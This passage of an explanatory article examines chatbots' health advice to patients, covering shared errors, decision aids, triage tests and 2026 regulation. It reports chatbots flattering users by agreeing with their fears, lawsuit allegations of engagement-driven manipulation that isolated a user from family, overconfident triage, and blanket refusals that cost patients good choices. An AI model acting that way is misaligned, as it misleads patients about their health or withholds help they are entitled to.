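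Ordinary trials would probably miss harm this rare. If chatbots caused one death per 20,000 users, a trial that gave a chatbot to 1,298 real patients would have about a 94% chance of recording no such death. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, and the same rate among that many people would mean about 11,500 deaths. Because trials can miss rare harms, drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a medicine.

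Other advisers also cause rare, severe harm. Surgeons sometimes perform unnecessary operations, and some patients with curable cancer have died after choosing alternative medicine. The relevant question is whether chatbots make such outcomes more or less common than the advice they replace, and lawsuits and surveys are not enough to answer it.

### Errors shared by millions of people

Some critics consider chatbots' errors worse than relatives' errors because a chatbot can give millions of people the same wrong advice at once. Relatives also give bad advice, but their mistakes vary: one may recommend herbs and another may insist on an operation, while others give correct advice.

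Shared errors do not in themselves mislead more people on average than separate ones. If a million patients each ask a relative the same question, and each relative has a separate 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 patients get a wrong answer. If they all ask a chatbot that has a 1% chance of giving everyone the same wrong answer, it misleads either nobody or the whole million, but the average is still 10,000. However, the chatbot could cause a disaster, for example if a million people stopped the same medicine in the same month.

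Shared errors are also harder for patients to notice. Ray's brother may correct a chatbot's error from his own experience, but if he checks it with the same chatbot, he may repeat the error and appear to confirm it. Patients lose this independent check as more of the people around them rely on the same few models. Consulting a different company's chatbot may not help much, since the five chatbots in the BMJ Open test performed about equally well overall, though they may not have made the same mistakes.

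Defenders of chatbots can reply that an error shared by all of a model's users is easier to correct than the mistakes of millions of relatives, because the company can change the model for everyone in a day. But the error gets corrected only if someone notices it and the company acts. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died, but it had already announced the removal, so it was not responding to her death.

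Chatbots' answers are also less consistent than the argument requires. In the experiment based on Cochrane reviews, nearly a quarter of the pairs of answers to identical questions disagreed. Often, the same tendency in a chatbot leads to different errors for different users. A chatbot that tends to agree with users, for example, gives a man who fears surgery reasons to avoid it, but gives a man who fears cancer reasons to have the operation. These errors vary from person to person, as relatives' mistakes do, but they have a common cause that the chatbot's company could fix.

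Doctors also share errors, because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. In Rapid City, one surgeon's belief in removing the breast affected nearly every local woman with early breast cancer. Shared errors are most concerning when a chatbot replaces several independent advisers, and least concerning when it replaces a search engine that already showed everyone much the same pages.

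### Family approval and commercial interests

A chatbot has no personal stake in which treatment a patient chooses. A man who dreads incontinence more than cancer can say so to a chatbot without upsetting his wife, and he can reject its suggestion without having to discuss it afterwards. This could give patients under pressure from their families more freedom, because they can explore an option before having to defend it.

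However, a company that earns money from frequent users has some reason to make its chatbot agree with patients, who tend to find agreement pleasant. Winters's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI put engagement and profit before safety, and used what ChatGPT had learned about his religious beliefs to keep him using it. These claims come from lawyers who are suing the company. A chatbot can also become agreeable without anyone intending it, if a company trains its model on replies that users rated highly, but false reassurance is no safer for the patient when it is unintended.

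Commercial interests can also give chatbot companies a reason to make their advice accurate, since a company known for dangerous advice would lose customers and face more lawsuits. Other advisers have commercial interests too. American urologists who bought a stake in radiotherapy services went on to use radiotherapy far more, and people who promote miracle cures online often sell them. A chatbot would compare well with such advisers, but less well with a salaried doctor who earns the same whatever the patient decides.

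A relative's stake in the decision is also useful, because a wife who will have to live with the result has good reason to want it to be right. She can also notice things the patient does not report. Wan's parents, who live in China, said she had once shared almost everything with them. Someone living with her might have seen the confusion she described to ChatGPT and called a doctor. One of Winters's lawyers, Meetali Jain, argues that the chatbot "injects itself as a wedge" between users and the people in their lives. Whether that happened to Winters is for the court to decide, but the concern is reasonable for anyone who stops talking to family because a chatbot is easier to talk to.

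Patients who ask a chatbot about something they would rather not tell their family, such as a sexual problem, risk having strangers read the conversation. Swenson and Sanders report that in the summer of 2025, people found private ChatGPT conversations through Google because a public website had listed them without the users' knowledge.

### People with the least access to care

People who cannot see a doctor have the most to gain from a chatbot. In the worked example, a patient who had only relatives or an online search for advice gains 15 percentage points, compared with 2 for a patient who already has a doctor.

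People without a doctor may also be the least able to tell when a chatbot is wrong. All five chatbots in the BMJ Open test gave answers that were hard to follow for people without higher education, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. The references were little help, because no chatbot produced a fully accurate and complete list. An uninsured patient who doubts an answer may have to either trust it or ignore it, whereas an educated patient with a family doctor can ask about it at the next appointment.

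Suppose that half of the 28 people in the example who used the chatbot instead of relatives or a search can check what they read, and they make a good choice 80% of the time. The other half cannot check, and they make a good choice 60% of the time. The average is still 70%, and the group still makes 4.2 more good choices. But the people who can check make 3.5 of these, and the others make only 0.7. The chatbot would then help both groups while widening the gap between them.

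People who struggle to check a chatbot's answer would also struggle to check a web page or a relative's advice. The chatbot puts them at a disadvantage only if its errors are harder to notice than those in the advice it replaces. This is plausible, because a chatbot can state a wrong answer fluently and confidently. But patients can also ask a chatbot for simpler wording as often as they need, which they can't do with a leaflet and may be embarrassed to do with a doctor.

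People with the best access to advice can do without chatbots. Tamara Ruppart, a director in Los Angeles with a family history of breast cancer, told Swenson and Sanders that she asks the doctors in her husband's family instead, because a chatbot feels too risky. Someone with no doctor to ask may get no advice at all if they avoid chatbots.

The documented cases do not show that people without access to care suffer most of the harm. Wan, for example, had doctors and a well-paid job until Amazon decided to lay her off. But people without access to care may be missing from the record because they lack that access. A case report requires a doctor who saw the patient, and a lawsuit requires a lawyer and usually a copy of the conversation. Even good advice may be of limited use to people without access, since a man who learns from a chatbot that he needs a scan still has to find one he can afford.

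## Ways to make chatbot advice safer and leave the choice with the patient

Decision aids are the best-tested way to inform a patient's choice without steering it. According to the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey and colleagues, 2024), a decision aid should, at a minimum, make clear that the patient has a choice, give the evidence on each option's benefits and harms, and help the patient work out how much each benefit and harm matters to them.

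A decision aid for Ray would first list his options, including radiotherapy, which he has ruled out, so that he could check whether he had a good reason. It would then give the outcomes of each option as numbers of men out of 100, and end with an exercise to clarify his values. In ProtecT, surgery prevented the cancer from spreading in about 5 men out of 100 and left roughly 10 more wearing pads. Ray could rate how much he would mind each outcome, then consider whether he would accept two extra chances in 100 of needing pads for every one chance in 100 of avoiding spread.

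The updated Cochrane review of decision aids covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, including 11 studies of prostate cancer treatment. As Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*, people who received decision aids knew more and judged the risks more accurately than people who had usual care. They also felt better informed, their choices matched their values more closely, and their consultations were not much longer.

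In Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*, usual care could mean general information or nothing at all, so some of the benefit may come from having any decent information. Stacey and colleagues found that 161 of the studies gave too little detail about whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid. People who know they have had extra help may report feeling better informed for that reason alone, though this would not explain higher scores on a knowledge test. NZ Doctor reports that there is still too little evidence on whether patients keep to the option they chose, and that no study measured whether their health turned out better in the ways they cared about.

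### What a chatbot can copy

A chatbot can list options, give outcome numbers and ask about the patient's values. Unlike a leaflet, it can also explain a biopsy grade in simpler words and answer repeated follow-up questions. But doctors and patients can check a decision aid's fixed content once for everyone, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply each time and may contradict its last one even when the question is identical.

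A decision aid also covers options the patient did not think to ask about. If Ray asks a chatbot only about recovery from surgery, the reply may never mention monitoring. To avoid this, the chatbot could take its options and numbers from an existing decision aid and use its own words only to explain them. This approach would need its own trials, because the 209 trials in the review compared decision aids with usual care.

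### Changes to the chatbot's replies

Patients often leave out important facts, so a chatbot should ask for them before it answers. For Ray, these include the grade of the cancer, his PSA level, his scan results and any other serious illness. In the test by Google's researchers, people thought a version of Gemini that did this was more helpful, but nobody checked whether its answers were more accurate. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that newer GPT models are more likely than older ones to ask follow-up questions. The questions should come at the top of the reply, where people are less likely to overlook them.

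When a question is loaded, the chatbot could begin its reply by restating it neutrally. If Ray writes that surgery is the only safe course and asks how soon he can have it, the restated question would be whether surgery, monitoring or radiotherapy suits a man with a low-risk cancer. The experiments in which loaded wording changed the answers support this idea, but they did not test whether restating the question helps. A chatbot that removed everything other people had said would also lose the urologist's reasons along with the wife's mistaken claim, and models told to look for false premises also reported them in many questions that had none. Ray should be able to see the restated question and correct it.

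Chatbots should give absolute risks for every option, over the same period and out of the same number of people. This measure has better support than most, because experiments have shown that people find a treatment more attractive when its effects are given in relative terms, and decision aids that present outcomes in numbers improve people's understanding of risk. A chatbot can still get a number wrong, so it should name the trial the figures come from so that the patient's doctor can check them.

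A chatbot should also ask what matters to the patient and use the answer in its recommendation. In Basu's small test, models acknowledged patients' preferences every time but changed their recommendations only slightly. Asking first does not guarantee that the choice stays with the patient, because in the German experiment with invented drugs, advice swayed patients most when it came after they had stated a preference. If Ray asks for a recommendation, the chatbot could explain which of his values the recommendation depends on. For example, it could say that monitoring fits a man who dreads incontinence more than a small risk of spread, and that surgery might suit him better if he dreaded the spread more.

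Some replies should start with the signs that need urgent care, because a patient may not read to the end. A chatbot's stated confidence is not a reliable way to decide which replies need this. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

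Finally, a chatbot should make clear when a decision needs a doctor, and why. Ray can weigh incontinence against anxiety at home, but only a pathologist can confirm the grade of his cancer. Reducing a prescribed drug, as Bowen Wan did, may require blood tests and a doctor who can respond if something goes wrong. Ending every answer with advice to consult a professional does not distinguish these cases from harmless ones.

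### What the companies offer and what outside tests found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic followed four days later with Claude for Healthcare. Both let people connect their medical records, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. This could mean fewer missing facts, because patients no longer have to remember every test result, but it doesn't give the model information about what they value.

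OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes the product as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments, "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company's later post, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, reports that doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies for missing context, excessive confidence and unclear next steps. These are the right faults to look for, but the number of replies reviewed measures effort rather than how patients fare.

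Microsoft opened a waiting list for Copilot Health in March 2026. The service explains laboratory results, helps patients prepare questions for their doctor and searches for doctors who accept their insurance, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Microsoft has also given more weight to information from credible health organisations in 50 countries. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, the company adds that more than 230 outside doctors advise on the service and that it does not train its models on users' health data. Google has mainly contributed research on a version of Gemini that asks questions.

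In the best-known outside test, mentioned earlier, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow in 52% of emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 answers. The service also recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. When the wording of a case made the symptoms sound less serious, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, as epocrates reports in *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Patients could also get less urgent advice if they repeat a relative's assurance that it is probably nothing.

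The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from only four cases, each in 16 versions, and that 33 of the 64 answers recommended care that was too slow. The instructions also required the model to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team gave the basic versions of the four cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in different formats.

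| How the models received and answered the four emergencies | Advice too slow |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style instructions | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer limited to one letter | 21% |
| Patient-style message, answer in free text | 50% |

The models seem to have done worse in free text, but in every failure they advised same-day care, which the judges scored as less than an emergency. In 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency depended on something the patient had to check or report. In a real conversation the patient could reply, and the advice might then become more urgent. In a related experiment on a single asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the letter for emergency care at most 6 times out of 25.

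Neither study therefore gives a reliable figure for how often a current chatbot would keep a real patient away from the emergency department. Conditional advice is sensible if the patient follows it, but people in the British experiment often ignored the relevant part of a conversation. Both studies tested judgments about how soon someone should seek care. A test for Ray's purposes would instead check whether the chatbot lists all his options, gives correct figures and responds to what he values.

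### Changes to the consultation

Doctors can make chatbot advice safer without waiting for companies or regulators to act. Most of what follows consists of suggestions supported by indirect evidence at best.

A doctor could begin by asking what the patient has read or heard about the treatment, and from whom. The source matters because several opinions may come from the same place. If Ray says that his wife and a chatbot both favour surgery, his urologist can ask whether he told the chatbot what his wife thinks. Patients also need to feel that they can mention a chatbot. Most of the surveyed users in Sichuan did mention theirs, perhaps because the hospital had supplied it. A neutral question from the doctor might make patients feel as free to talk about ChatGPT.

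If the patient agrees, the doctor and patient could read the chatbot conversation together, including the patient's question. The question shows which facts the patient left out and whose opinions they included. Ray's urologist might notice that Ray never mentioned the grade of his cancer, which would explain an alarming answer better than any fault in the model. They could then add the grade and see whether the answer changes. The patient should choose what to show, because the conversation may also include private matters, such as complaints about a spouse.

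A doctor with nine minutes cannot go through a chatbot's long answer line by line with the patient and correct it. It would be quicker to ask which sentence worried the patient most or changed their mind. In the recorded English consultations, GPs were often able to answer a specific worry like this. The doctor could then use a decision aid to replace the chatbot's figures with checked ones.

Relatives should join the discussion if the patient wants them there, as NICE advises. Ray's wife might worry less if she heard the urologist explain how closely he would watch the cancer, and she could ask him questions directly instead of through Ray and a chatbot. If a relative seems to be making the decision, the doctor should also see the patient alone. The same applies if a relative has been typing the questions into the chatbot, because its answers may reflect the relative's priorities.

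### The rules in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law on AI in clinical care for the state legislature to consider in 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft divides AI systems by what they do before a clinician decides. An assistive system can suggest a diagnosis but takes no clinical action until a licensed clinician approves. A directive system acts first, following written rules approved in advance. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without a clinician meaningfully reviewing its output.

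Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician checks the output for that particular patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample of outputs does not count, and neither does a check by someone with too little time to judge. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits. Patients could sue whoever controls such a system, including its developer, for malpractice, as they could a health care provider.

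If Ray's hospital used a chatbot to draft a comparison of his options, and his urologist corrected the draft before sending it to him, the chatbot would be an assistive system. If the hospital instead let Ray chat with the program directly, no clinician could check each reply before he read it. The program might then count as autonomous, depending on whether recommending surgery amounts to diagnosing or treating. The same uncertainty applies to a general chatbot that he uses at home. If the law did cover that chatbot, the company behind it would need an agreement with Utah and could face a malpractice claim.

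Under such an agreement in Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing AI that helps renew existing prescriptions, with a licensed practitioner still authorising every request, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). Even so, the state's medical licensing board recommended in April that the programme stop while discussions continued, because it believes that renewals require a clinician to reassess the patient. Nationally, 22 states had passed 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July, so patients' protection increasingly depends on where they live.

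The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but does not currently oversee general chatbots, according to MedTech Dive. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, which produces text or images. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to software that supports doctors' decisions, but kept its oversight of software that replaces clinical judgement or affects urgent care (Orrick, *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables*, 2026). Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said of programs that only provide information, like ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (MeriTalk, *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*).

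In August the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts or directs the user, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not settle which functions count as devices. The FDA's page about the discussion paper says it changes no policy.

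For now, a company does not need FDA approval for a general chatbot to discuss Ray's treatment with him. If the agency did apply its two measures, it would rate explaining the ProtecT results as less risky than telling him to have the operation. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives telling a patient to seek emergency care as an example of more directive output. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could therefore make its chatbot vaguer about emergencies, where patients most need a direct answer.

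How European law treats a chatbot also depends heavily on what its maker intends it for. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment. An independent body would normally have to assess a chatbot designed to help men choose between surgery and monitoring before a company could sell it. The requirements would be stricter because the decision could lead to surgery. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds duties such as risk management and human oversight, though these duties do not yet apply. A general chatbot whose maker states that it is not for diagnosis or treatment will usually escape the device rules, even if it gives Ray the same answer. Such a disclaimer does not always suffice, because the rules also take account of how the company advertises its product. The AI Act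 still requires the maker of a general chatbot to ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine.

### Could caution drive people to worse advice?

Critics of stricter rules and more cautious chatbots can argue that people whom a chatbot refuses to advise may ask a forum, a relative or a less careful chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. This objection is strongest for people without a doctor, who would lose the best advice they can get.

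The invented figures used earlier to compare chatbots with other advice show how much depends on who responds to the caution. In that example, 14 of every 100 users replaced a doctor with a chatbot, 28 replaced relatives or a search, and 58 used it alongside a doctor. If the chatbot refused every question about treatment and everyone returned to their previous source, the first group would gain 2.10 good choices, but the others would lose 5.36:

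> 14 × 0.15 − 28 × 0.15 − 58 × 0.02 = 2.10 − 4.20 − 1.16 = −3.26

If a warning instead sent only the 14 back to a doctor and left everyone else's use unchanged, the group would make 2.10 more good choices. On these figures, a warning that reaches the right people is a good safeguard, unlike a blanket refusal.

Most of these measures would make a chatbot's answer more useful without withholding anything. A neutral restatement, a complete list of options and a question about values give patients no reason to go elsewhere, unless the questions become tiresome. General disclaimers are easier to criticise. The man who poisoned himself with bromide needed someone to ask why he wanted to replace chloride, and a line in the terms of use is no substitute for that question. Too many warnings may also lead people to ignore them, which is a real risk if a chatbot recommends unnecessarily urgent care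 for two-thirds of minor problems.

Warnings also have to suit people's circumstances. Telling an uninsured patient to see a doctor may achieve little, but a chatbot could explain which symptoms need urgent care, what a pharmacist could check and where to find a low-cost clinic.
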